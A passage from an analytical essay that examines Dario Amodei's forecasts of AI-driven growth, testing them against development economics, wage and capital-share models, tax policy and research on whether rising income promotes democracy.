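Sub-Saharan Africa would therefore come close to China's level only at the end of Amodei's range. Even that estimate is generous, because he refers to growth in total GDP, and the region's population grows by about 2.5% a year. If GDP grew 20% a year, income per head would grow about 17% a year and reach about $9,700 after ten years. If China grew 4% a year, it would by then be at about $19,000.

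The comparison with the United States is weaker. At 20% growth a year, a country must start above $12,000 per person to pass $75,000 in ten years. China and Mexico do, but most people in the developing world live in poorer countries. India, at about $2,700 per person in 2024, would reach about $17,000. To pass $75,000 in that time, it would have to grow by about 39% a year.

Exchange rates make these figures less reliable. Nigeria's currency lost roughly two-thirds of its value against the dollar in 2023 and 2024, so the country's GDP in dollars fell sharply even though its output rose slightly. But currencies tend to strengthen in countries that grow fast for a long time. If a currency gained 3% a year after inflation, $2,000 growing at 20% a year would become about $16,600 in ten years.

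Comparing incomes by what they can buy locally avoids most of this problem and makes Amodei's claim more plausible. On that measure China is only about five times as rich as sub-Saharan Africa, a gap that 17% growth per head would almost close in ten years. India starts at about $11,000 and would end at about $68,000, not far below his figure for the United States. His calculations are therefore too optimistic in the market dollars he uses but roughly right in purchasing power. Whether any large country could grow at 20% is a much harder question.

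### The East Asian precedent

Amodei's precedent is the "sustained ~10%" growth of several East Asian economies in the late twentieth century. China fits best, since its total output grew by about 10% a year for roughly three decades from 1978. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore averaged nearer 8–9% over about thirty years. None of the four sustained growth near 20% for a decade. Guyana did grow by at least 20% every year from 2020 to 2024, but it has fewer than a million people and had just started pumping oil from a huge offshore field.

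Growth at 20% a year would also require very high investment. Suppose, as in the earlier growth example, that capital is worth 2.5 years of output and 5% of it wears out each year. For capital to grow as fast as output, a country growing at 10% must invest (0.10 + 0.05) × 2.5, or 37.5% of its output, which is close to what China invested. A country growing at 20% must invest 62.5%. Sub-Saharan Africa invests a little over 20% of its output. Either foreigners would have to supply much of the difference, or AI would have to make each machine and building far more productive.

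Amodei's 20% growth figure also seems to count some growth twice. It adds ten points from better economic decisions to ten from the spread of technology. But good decisions made East Asia grow largely by bringing in foreign machines and methods, so the first ten points already include much of the growth from spreading technology. AI could provide newer technology to spread, but it is hard to see why the two contributions would simply add up.

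Amodei credits East Asia's success to planners who pulled "a few key levers", such as promoting exports and not relying on natural resources. He suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might do as well or better. But these policies have been public knowledge for decades, and few governments could enforce them against powerful interests. South Korea gave cheap loans to companies that met export targets and cut off companies that missed them. An AI adviser could tell a minister which company to cut off, but if the company belongs to the president's cousin, the minister probably already knows and can't act for political reasons.

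Amodei acknowledges much of this difficulty. He writes that corruption and poverty worsen each other and that some governments will be sceptical of AI advice. He doubts that AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", which is that a central planner lacks the information about millions of buyers and sellers that prices reflect. He does not want governments to hand economic policy over to AI even if it could. AI would then improve only a few decisions, which makes ten extra percentage points of growth harder to explain.

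AI would help more where a government is willing to reform but lacks trained people. Drafting a customs code or checking whether a road is worth building takes experts whom many poor countries cannot hire. By mid-2026 more than 80 countries had published national AI strategies, but according to the World Bank, Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries that had. A published strategy is weak evidence that a government can act, but the lack of one in the other 24 suggests that few of the poorest governments are preparing to take AI's advice.

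### When cheap labour stops being an advantage

East Asia grew mainly by exporting goods made by low-paid workers. Factories took in millions of people from farms, and foreign customers forced the factories to improve. The economist Dani Rodrik has long argued that this route is becoming harder to follow, because developing countries' opportunities to industrialise now run out sooner, and at lower incomes, than they did for earlier industrialisers.

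Smarter robots could narrow it further. Suppose a shirt costs $10 to make in a rich country, of which $6 is labour. A poor country pays a tenth of the wage but needs twice as many hours, so its labour costs $1.20. With $1.50 for shipping, the imported shirt costs $6.70, and production moves to the poor country. Now suppose robots costing $1 per shirt replace 90% of the labour. The rich country can make the shirt for $5.60. With the same robots, the poor country can deliver it for about $6.60, including shipping. Production moves back to the rich country, even though wages in the poor country haven't changed.

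The World Bank makes the same general point about robots and notes that services may be affected too. Call centres and back offices have created many jobs in India and the Philippines. On one large freelance platform, jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025. Other studies find no effect, or suggest that AI could increase outsourcing by making these workers more productive. For now, factory work may be a safer route for poor countries than call-centre work, because robots are still much worse at handling cloth and cables than chatbots are at serving customers.

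Amodei calls automation an important challenge for countries that have not yet industrialised, and leaves it for economists and policymakers to solve. This is a serious gap in his argument, because he takes his growth rate from countries that exported cheap manufactured goods, and powerful AI is the technology most likely to make cheap labour less valuable.

Some developing countries are gaining exports from AI development. About half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems come from developing countries, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand. Malaysia spent decades assembling chips and now designs some of its own. But these countries already had factories, so a country with hardly any can learn little from their success.

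### Electricity, profits and phones

Access to AI depends on things that many poor countries lack. The World Bank reports that in 2024, 32% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet access. Almost nine in ten of the region's 10-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text. Meanwhile, the large American AI companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's GDP.

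Profits may also go abroad, though the host country's GDP would still include them. If a foreign company ran an automated mine with foreign AI, the host country's GDP could rise sharply while local people received little beyond the taxes the company paid and a few wages. A country could then meet Amodei's growth target without its people catching up.

Amodei's best reply is that mobile phones spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa without help from charities. Phone companies could put up towers and sell airtime in small amounts even where the state worked badly. AI can use the same networks, and the computing can happen elsewhere. The World Bank adds that developers can adapt free models such as DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen to local languages without spending billions on training. Small models can run offline on a phone, and one of them, Nuru, diagnosed diseased leaves better than agricultural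 advisers did.

Most African adults got a mobile phone, yet income per head in sub-Saharan Africa has hardly grown since the mid-2010s, so the phone is a good precedent for access to AI but a poor one for growth. Free models may also become scarcer, since developers have openly released a shrinking share of notable new models since 2020. Under Amodei's entente strategy, a country's access to the best systems could also depend on its politics.

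The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that high public debt rules out costly AI industrial policies for many developing countries, but that better governance would still help businesses put AI to productive use.

### Would the gap between countries widen?

In December 2025 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warned of a "Next Great Divergence" that would reverse recent decades of narrowing inequality between countries. Its regional chief economist, Philip Schellekens, told reporters that AI was "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025). UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) makes the warning conditional, saying that without strong policy action gaps can grow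 because countries start from such different positions.

AI use has spread quickly but unevenly. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* counts 1.2 billion users after three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. But most people live in developing countries, so the share of people who use AI is a better measure of the gap. That share is two in three in some rich countries and close to 5% in many low-income countries.

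In the most recent comparison, by Microsoft, 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The share was 64.3% in Singapore, 40.6% in South Korea and 33.0% in the United States. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) put it at 13.4% in Thailand.

On average, 28.8% of working-age adults used generative AI in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and 16.2% did in the Global South. Microsoft (2026) had put the figures at 27.5% and 15.4% one quarter earlier, so the gap grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points. But use grew slightly faster in the South in proportional terms, by about 5.2% against 4.7%. Both changes are small, and the data are imperfect. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft estimates use from activity on its own products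 and adjusts for people's access to devices. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) cautions that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

Businesses in developing countries are not far behind American ones in simple uses of AI. In World Bank surveys in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, about 20% of firms with at least five workers had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States. For AI agents and automated workflows, which probably matter more for productivity, the figures were 10% and 24%.

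The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) suggests that developing countries could achieve in a decade what might have taken a century, if they improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions. This is much like Amodei's view, but the bank's growth figures are far more modest. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 4.1% to 4.9% a year in developing countries and from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced ones. These figures cover the AI of this decade, so they do not show what powerful AI could do later.

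Even so, they show how AI could help every country and still slow convergence. With AI, developing countries would still grow faster than advanced economies, but the gap in growth rates would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. Their total output would then take about 56 years to double relative to that of advanced economies, compared with about 25 years without AI.

The World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones. It attributes about two-thirds of that gap to wider adoption in advanced economies, so much of the gap could close if developing countries adopted AI more widely. The kinds of jobs people do explain only part of the difference in adoption. In 2025, an internet user in a high-income country was 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, although the share of jobs that AI could affect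 was only about three times as high.

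## Wages, ownership and inequality

Amodei's fifth premise is that people within each country share in the gains from AI. He treats this as three problems. The first is ordinary people's access to the new treatments and devices, about which he is fairly optimistic. The second is inequality of wealth, which he says "seems harder". The third is whether most people will still be able to earn a living, which he says he discusses only briefly because of "a lack of clear answers".

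A country could solve one of these problems without solving the others. If the state paid for everybody's medicine, a few families could still own most of the companies. If everybody owned an equal share of the companies, people could live well on dividends even if nobody wanted to hire them.

Amodei is optimistic about access in rich countries for two reasons. First, markets tend to make valuable technologies cheaper. Mobile phones began as a luxury, and today most people have phones of similar quality. Second, he expects citizens to demand treatments that greatly improve their lives, and rich states to be able to provide them.

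Both reasons apply well to mass-produced goods such as tablets and vaccines, but less well to treatments that take many hours of skilled human care. Patents also keep new medicines expensive, and some gene therapies have list prices above $2 million. Patents last about 20 years from filing, longer than the 5 to 10 years the essay covers, so early access would depend on insurers and governments. People ultimately fund insurers and governments out of their incomes, so access would be harder to guarantee if wages fell.

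### Comparative advantage

In 2024 Amodei expected comparative advantage to keep people in work for a while, even if AI became better than people at everything. Suppose an hour of AI computing can produce 100 reports or 10 lessons, and an hour of a person's work can produce one report or one lesson. Producing a lesson with AI means giving up 10 reports, while having the person teach it means giving up only one. If the person teaches the lesson, the AI can write those 10 reports, so the person could earn up to the value of 10 reports for an hour's work.

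In this example, the person has a job however good the AI becomes, but the job may not pay a living wage. If an hour of AI computing costs $100, an AI lesson costs $10, and a school has no reason to pay a person more than that for the same lesson. If the price of computing falls to $1 an hour, the most the person can earn per lesson is 10 cents. The person's comparative advantage hasn't changed, and the pay for one lesson still buys 10 reports, but it covers very little food or rent unless those have become cheaper too.

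Jobs may even disappear if hiring a person costs more than the work is worth. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that if AI were thousands of times more productive than people, "tiny transaction costs" could make trading with people pointless.

### The cost of computing as a limit on pay

The same logic applies to any task that AI can do completely. If a computer can do the work for $20, competition will eventually stop employers from paying a person much more than that. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, $20 of AI work would cost about $1.50 after one year and $0.12 after two.

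Most wages would not fall nearly that fast. Epoch AI measured the cost of reaching a given score on a test, and most jobs include tasks that AI can't yet do reliably. The price of computing may also stay high because chips are scarce. A chip that does somebody's accounts can't do medical research at the same time, so its price depends on what other users would pay for it.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. If AI needed as much computing as a brain to do a person's job, those computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people. But today's language models seem to need far less. Bara estimates that they use 10^11 to 10^13 operations a second, which would let the same computers replace at least 100 million people. Scarce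 computing may therefore protect pay for a few years, but it is hard to rely on for longer.

Physical work offers more protection, since machines may take it over last. Cheaper office work could even raise manual workers' pay. If AI sped up design and permitting, for example, developers could start more buildings and would need more builders.

Some jobs may survive because customers or citizens want a person to do them. *What will remain for people to do*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes tasks where people prefer a human from tasks where they want one to exercise moral judgement. Cheaper computing would not lower the pay for such work in the same way, since the customer is buying the human involvement. Amodei doubts there is enough of this work, pointing out that many people already find AI easier to talk to about personal problems than a therapist. He may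 be underestimating how much people value human company, but these jobs would have to employ nearly everybody, and their customers would need incomes from somewhere.

### What the models predict for wages

Economists who model average wages reach different results mainly because they make different assumptions about which tasks will remain for people. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume that machines take over simple tasks first and then more complex ones. Automation crowds workers into fewer tasks, while investment gives them more machines to work with. If enough complex tasks always remain for people, wages can rise for ever. If machines eventually do every task, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before that point if automation outpaces investment. Anthropic (2026) cites this work for a scenario in which output doubles while wages collapse.

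Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, is less pessimistic about wages but more pessimistic about labour's share of income. He divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, and no wage can exceed the value of the computing that would replace the worker. If H is the computing needed to replace all human work and Q is the computing the economy has, labour's share can't exceed H/(Q + H), which is 1% when Q is 99 times H. Since computing keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, the share falls towards zero.

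Total wages still end up higher than before AI in Restrepo's model. He imagines some workers moving to a zone without AI and producing things the old way. They could earn their old wages there, so a competitive economy must pay workers as a group at least as much outside it. The argument has a large gap, which Restrepo acknowledges. People in the zone would need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. The result also applies only to workers as a group, so many individuals could lose a great deal.

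Wages can fall in both models. In Korinek and Suh's model, they collapse from the high level people earn while production still requires their work. Restrepo finds a similar fall when better software suddenly automates the last task that a group of workers can do. His reassuring result compares wages with those in an economy that has no AI computing, so it doesn't rule out a fall from today's wages.

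Weak links would greatly improve the outlook for workers. In the earlier example where people kept 10% of tasks, those tasks grew to 92% of spending once machines became 100 times as productive. Bara gives physical and cognitive work equal weight in the economy and gets a milder result, in which workers keep half of all income as long as machines can't do the physical work.

The tasks that slow growth are also the ones that keep workers valuable, which is a problem for Amodei's argument. His highest growth figures probably require machines to take over most of these tasks, and the more they take over, the harder it becomes for people to share in the gains through wages.

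Anthropic's model of the US economy in 2030 shows how this could happen within a few years. In the table, the model's GDP figures are multiplied by its labour and capital shares. The first row shows the economy without AI, as implied by the model's percentages, with today's labour share of about 60%.

| Scenario for 2030 | GDP | Labour share | Income of workers | Income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
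| No further effect from AI | $33.5 trillion | 60% | $20.1 trillion | $13.4 trillion |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 59.4% | $20.3 trillion | $13.8 trillion |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 56.1% | $20.4 trillion | $15.9 trillion |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 45.2% | $20.1 trillion | $24.3 trillion |

Workers as a group earn about $20 trillion in every scenario. In the extreme scenario, the economy is about a third larger, and capital owners receive practically all of the increase. Knowledge workers' wages fall by more than 10%, while other workers' wages rise. Some economists who reviewed the model doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. The model also doesn't track individual workers, so it shows only roughly how losing a job would affect them.

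### Who owns the capital

If capital receives most of the income, people's living standards will depend much more on what they own. Amodei notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP, equivalent to about $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk had already passed this with roughly $700 billion. Amodei can imagine AI creating personal fortunes "well into the trillions". He and Anthropic's other co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

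In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say they think wealth could become far more concentrated than this. They build on Thomas Piketty's argument that the rich pull ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers to use it. A third hammer is of little use to somebody with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Trammell and Patel argue that once robots can swing the hammers, accumulating capital will no longer lower returns and raise wages in this way.

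Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, where everybody has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Poorer households with assets often own a house, which would gain little value from automation. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private, so ordinary savers can't easily invest in them.

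Small differences in saving can then lead to very large differences in wealth. Suppose investments return 20% a year. One family has $1 million and reinvests 80% of its returns, while another has $100,000 and reinvests 40%. After 30 years, the richer family has about $86 million and the other has about $1 million. The poorer family's wealth has grown tenfold, but the richer family now has about 85 times as much as the poorer one, up from 10 times. A family that started with nothing and couldn't earn a wage would still have nothing.

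Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share could rise a lot but doubts that it would approach 100%. For capital to grow without limit, new machines must earn enough to cover their loss of value and reward people for saving, however many machines already exist. Rapid progress makes this harder because old hardware quickly becomes obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, new machines must keep earning 33% a year. If they don't, capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

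This is a good reply to the claim that a few dynasties would end up owning nearly everything, but it is less reassuring about inequality in general. If capital's share of income rose to 70% and then stopped, workers would still receive half the share they have today.

### Bargaining power and the choice of technology

These models mostly assume competitive markets, in which people earn what their work adds to output. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that how gains are shared also depends on power. Higher productivity raises wages if it makes firms want more workers and if workers have enough power to claim part of the gain. Britain industrialised for decades before most workers' living standards clearly improved. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the improvement partly to trade unions and wider voting rights, and partly to new technologies that created work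 for people.

They also argue that societies can influence which technologies firms develop. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) summarises their view as being that firms can direct innovation towards automation and surveillance or towards tools that complement people. For example, a hospital might buy AI to replace some of its nurses or to help them do work that now requires a doctor.

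Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that companies can use AI to do the same work with fewer people or to do more with the same number, and that Anthropic tries to steer customers towards doing more. He expects the market to produce both eventually. Trammell and Patel call it hopeless to try to keep labour essential for ever by choosing the right technologies. They are probably right if AI becomes able to do every task, new or old. Until then, Acemoglu and Johnson's advice could greatly affect how many people lose their jobs and how quickly.

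### How Amodei's view changed

Amodei argued in 2024 that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10% and become much more productive. He thought that 10% would expand to employ almost everyone, perhaps even for a while after powerful AI arrived. This works only if demand grows enough. If lawyers can draft ten times as many contracts, they all stay employed only if clients want ten times as many or the lawyers find other work.

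In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In January 2026 he defended this at length, writing that farm workers could once move to factories, but AI is learning finance, consulting and law at the same time, so people who lose one kind of office job may find other kinds disappearing too. AI companies also look for the tasks their models do badly and train the next models on them, which removes the gaps that people might otherwise fill. He feared that people with lower cognitive ability could form an "underclass" with very low wages or no work. He thought slow adoption would only delay these effects.

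By June 2026, Amodei was warning that the economy could get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". Governments have usually had to weigh redistribution against growth. He suspects that with powerful AI, growth would come easily and the hard part would be sharing the gains.

Amodei already thought in 2024 that comparative advantage would eventually stop protecting people, but he now expects serious disruption within a few years and gives it much more attention. This warning follows from his optimism about growth, since AI able to produce 10–20% growth could probably do a great many jobs. If he is wrong about how quickly companies adopt AI, he is probably wrong about both the growth and the disruption. His prediction that AI can replace half of junior office staff also serves as good advertising to employers.

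### Jobs and wages so far

The most worrying evidence concerns young workers. The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to young workers in less exposed occupations. The most exposed occupations include software development and customer service. Employment of older workers in those occupations held steady or grew, and there was little sign of a change in pay.

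The comparison controlled for changes that affected a whole firm, so a general slump at technology companies can't easily explain the result. But firms might have cut junior jobs for other reasons, such as having hired too many programmers during the pandemic. Anthropic's framework cites this study and one by Anthropic researchers as evidence that entry-level employment has grown more slowly in occupations exposed to AI.

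In a large Danish study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their jobs and pay. Chatbots had spread quickly, but they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than about 1%. People saved only about 3% of their working time, and little of that gain reached their wages.

Both findings could be right. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 5% of an occupation and their employment falls by 13%, the occupation's total employment falls by 0.65%. That would be hard to see in an average, though it would matter a great deal to new graduates. The Danish surveys were also from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could work alone for hours.

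Other studies also have mixed results. Ruan describes one that linked exposure to AI in Europe with employment growth, mostly in higher-skilled occupations and before generative AI, and another that found job losses from AI adoption across local labour markets in the United States. In customer support, AI raised productivity most for less experienced workers. This could help beginners, but a company whose beginners learn faster may also need fewer of them.

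The labour share does little to distinguish these possibilities. It was falling slowly in the United States long before chatbots, so a further small fall would not show that AI was responsible. Amodei agreed in January 2026 that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs. The weak effects so far don't refute his prediction, because its one-to-five-year window runs until 2030, but they show that AI can progress very rapidly for several years without causing mass unemployment.

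### Remedies and who would pay for them

Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework, published in June 2026, recommends different policies for unemployment at about 5%, at about 10%, and above any historical peak. At about 10%, its priority is to expand unemployment insurance. The table covers this and several of its other ideas for replacing or protecting income, along with taxes that could pay for them.

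| Policy | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | The government temporarily tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one | It helps only people who find another job, and results were better in the United States than in Canada and Germany |
| Retention incentives | Firms pay less tax if they retrain workers and move them into new roles | They can support unproductive firms, invite fraud and reward firms for keeping people they needed anyway |
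| Expanded unemployment insurance | Benefits automatically last longer in every state when unemployment is high | Many states run it on outdated systems that could not cope with the pandemic, and it misses people who never found a first job |
| Capital accounts | Everybody gets investments, possibly including shares in AI companies | They take years to grow |
| Basic income | Everybody gets a regular payment, whether or not they work | It is very expensive unless AI makes the economy much larger |
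| Taxes on AI use or AI firms | Governments tax computing, AI output or revenue | They also discourage useful AI, and customers may end up paying |
| Taxes on capital | Governments tax wealth, profits or investment gains | They can reduce investment or drive it abroad |

Wage insurance and retention incentives are sensible if the disruption is temporary. If work disappears permanently, they could make things worse by tying people's incomes more closely to jobs that no longer exist. Anthropic expects to phase some of them out in that case. The unemployment rate could be a misleading trigger, because it falls when people give up looking for work. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch wages, labour force participation and the labour share as well.

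Capital accounts would do little for someone who loses a job soon. An account that starts with $1,000 at birth and earns 7% a year holds about $3,400 after 18 years. At 20% a year, which might be possible in a much faster-growing economy, it would hold about $27,000. Even that would not replace a salary for long, so governments would have to contribute far more money or open accounts for people who are already adults.

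Whether the United States could afford a basic income depends mostly on growth. Paying about 270 million adults $12,000 a year would cost roughly $3.2 trillion. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, capital owners receive about $11 trillion more in 2030 than they would without AI, so a 30% tax on the increase would cover the cost. In the substantial scenario, they receive only $2.5 trillion more, so even a 100% tax on the increase would not cover it. Knowledge workers' wages stagnate in the substantial scenario, so it could be politically harder than the extreme one.

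A shift of income from workers to capital would also reduce government revenue as a share of GDP, because taxes on labour are generally higher. At tax rates of 30% on labour income and 15% on capital income, tax revenue in the extreme scenario would be only 20% higher than without AI, while GDP would be 32% higher. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) analyses how a higher capital share, among other long-term possibilities, would affect the federal debt.

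Anthropic is more specific about spending than about taxes on companies like itself. It recommends wage insurance and retention credits now, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the worst scenario, for which it lists capital gains taxes and levies on AI use as candidates. It had earlier published the idea of "taxes on automation" without necessarily endorsing it. Amodei went further in January, calling for progressive taxation that could target AI companies in particular. Anthropic has also committed $350 million to policy research and a fellowship programme, which may help governments learn what works but is far too little to replace lost wages.

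Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, but Albrecht objects that workers would bear its cost. If savers insist on earning 4% after tax, a 50% tax means new machines must earn 8% before tax. Firms then buy fewer machines, which makes workers less productive and lowers their wages. The objection is serious while people still work alongside machines. It matters less if AI has already pushed wages close to zero, because workers would then have little to lose from the tax and much to gain from the payments it funded.

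### Taxing profits across borders

Even a well-designed tax may fail if companies can move their profits. Suppose an AI company earns $10 billion in profit from customers in a country that taxes profits at 25%. It should owe $2.5 billion, but if its local branch pays $9 billion in licence fees to a subsidiary in a country with a 5% tax, the company owes $250 million in the first country and $450 million in the second. AI companies are well placed to do this because much of their value lies in software and patents that they can hold almost anywhere.

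More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, which shows that cooperation is possible. But in June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions, and most of the leading AI companies outside China are American.

Trammell and Patel also expect the machines themselves to become easier to move. Factories now need skilled workers nearby, but fully automated ones could go almost anywhere. Faster growth would also speed up the shift of capital to low-tax countries. If investors have equal amounts in two countries and send all their new investment to the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as the other in about a decade when returns are 5% a year, and in one year when returns are 100%. A successful tax haven could soon become too rich for other countries to pressure.

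Taxing land avoids this problem, but Trammell and Patel estimate that land and other natural resources account for only about 5% of income. Taxing consumption is more promising, because people move abroad much less readily than profits do. It also doesn't penalise saving. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everybody, would be efficient in a simple model of a fully automated economy. It could provide an income to people who no longer earn wages, but a few owners could still hold most of the capital.

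## Whether prosperity still supports democracy when labour is not needed

Amodei's sixth premise is that prosperity, free information and better institutions favour democracy. He writes that a better quality of life should, "all things equal", promote democracy, as it has in the past "to at least some extent". He expects better mental health, well-being and education to help most, because people who have more of these tend to support authoritarian leaders less. He also thinks that people want more self-expression once their other needs are met, and that democracy is one form of it.

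He is careful not to claim much more. He calls the historical link between development and democracy "a very loose trend" and notes that it has often reversed, including recently. Even a loose trend could help his case if its cause also operated in an economy run largely by AI, but that is doubtful because rulers in every economy so far have needed large numbers of people to work.

### Does wealth create democracy or preserve it?

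In 1959 the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued that industry, cities, wealth and education develop together and lead to democracy. This became known as modernisation theory, and a simple comparison of countries supports it. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) compared 147 countries in the 1990s on a democracy scale from 0 to 1. A country twice as rich as another scored about 0.13 higher on average.

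The correlation between wealth and democracy could arise in two ways. Dictatorships might become democracies as they grow richer, or countries might become democracies for unrelated reasons and stay democratic mainly if they are rich. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) tested these explanations with data on 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. It found that a country's level of development did not affect its chance of becoming a democracy, but that affluence made existing democracies more stable.

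An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce the pattern. Suppose every dictatorship, rich or poor, has a 2% chance each year of becoming a democracy, while 6% of poor democracies and only 0.5% of rich ones collapse each year. In the long run, 25% of poor countries and 80% of rich ones will be democratic, even though wealth does not make dictatorships any more likely to become democracies. The gap opens slowly. If every country starts as a dictatorship, after ten years about 18% of the rich ones and 14% of the poor ones are democracies. If Przeworski and Limongi are right, fast growth would help protect young democracies in poor countries, but it would do little for people in dictatorships within Amodei's 5 to 10 years.

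Other political scientists think wealth both helps bring democracy about and helps it last. Boix and Stokes compare Chile and Benin, which were both dictatorships in 1985, when Chile was about three times as rich. Chile became a democracy in 1990 and Benin in 1991. Chile's democracy has lasted, whereas Benin held a parliamentary election in 2019 without any opposition parties. This pair fits Przeworski and Limongi's finding fairly well, though two countries prove little. Larger comparisons give it less support. *Democratic Transitions* (Epstein, Bates and colleagues, 2005) counts partial democracies separately and concludes that modernisation theory "stands up well". *Democracy, Development and the International System* (Boix, 2011) argues that development both encourages transitions and stabilises democracies, though only under certain conditions.

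The link between prosperity and democracy also varies by region. *Level of Development and Democracy*, a study of Latin America from 1945 to 1996, finds that democracy sometimes survived there at low incomes and failed at moderately high ones.

### What happens as a country gets richer

Comparing rich countries with poor ones can mislead. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but something in their histories may explain both facts. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore asked whether a country such as Colombia becomes more democratic as it becomes richer itself. In simplified form, their model is:

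d(i,t) = α × d(i,t−1) + γ × y(i,t−1) + μ(t) + δ(i) + error

Here d is the democracy score of country i in period t, and y is the logarithm of its income per head. The term μ captures changes that affect the whole world, and δ captures each country's fixed characteristics. If income promotes democracy, γ should be positive. They found no significant effect.

Simpler comparisons in the same paper show the size of the difference. The last column of the table applies each slope to a country whose income rises about sixfold, as it would after ten years of 20% annual growth.

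| Comparison | Countries | Slope | Implied change in democracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich against poor countries, 1990s | 147 | 0.181 | +0.33 |
| Changes within countries, 1970–1995, Freedom House index | 102 | 0.032 | +0.06 |
| Changes within countries, 1970–1995, Polity index | 98 | −0.024 | −0.04 |
| Changes within countries, 1900–2000, Polity index | 37 | 0.035 | +0.06 |

These estimates are uncertain. The second row is compatible with a rise of up to about 0.27, which would be a big improvement but less than the first row implies. Acemoglu and colleagues also looked at changes in income that politics probably did not cause, using past savings rates and the incomes of a country's trading partners. They again found no effect, but acknowledge that neither test is perfect.

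Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues find that over the past 500 years the countries that grew most also became more democratic. They think this is because countries took different paths at a few critical moments, such as colonisation, and some of those paths led to both prosperity and democracy. They consider it possible, but less likely, that income promotes democracy only over more than a century. Neither explanation gives much support to a forecast for a single decade. In *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* (2007), they also question whether income keeps existing democracies stable.

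Critics have mainly attacked the method, which removes everything permanent about a country and, with it, much of the variation in income. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that this can make errors in the data more damaging. *Income and Democracy. A Comment*, a reply from the Kiel Institute, argues that their approach was bound to find no effect of income and that a small change to it reveals a strong one. *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* (Cervellati, Jung and colleagues, 2012) finds significant effects that differ between former colonies and other countries.

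Higher income therefore probably helps democracy in some countries, and there is better evidence that it preserves democracies than that it creates them. But none of these studies gives a good reason to expect many dictatorships to fall within ten years of getting richer.

### China

Amodei himself notes that American policymakers once expected free trade to liberalise China as it became richer, which "very much didn't happen". Income per head in China has risen about thirtyfold since 1978. If democracy rose with income within a single country as much as it does across countries, China's democracy score would have risen by about 0.6. Freedom House still gives China the lowest possible rating for political rights.

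One country cannot refute a loose trend, and South Korea and Taiwan both fit this one, becoming democracies after growing fast under authoritarian governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that their governments needed to invest in education and the rule of law, and that these investments helped bring about democracy after about two generations.

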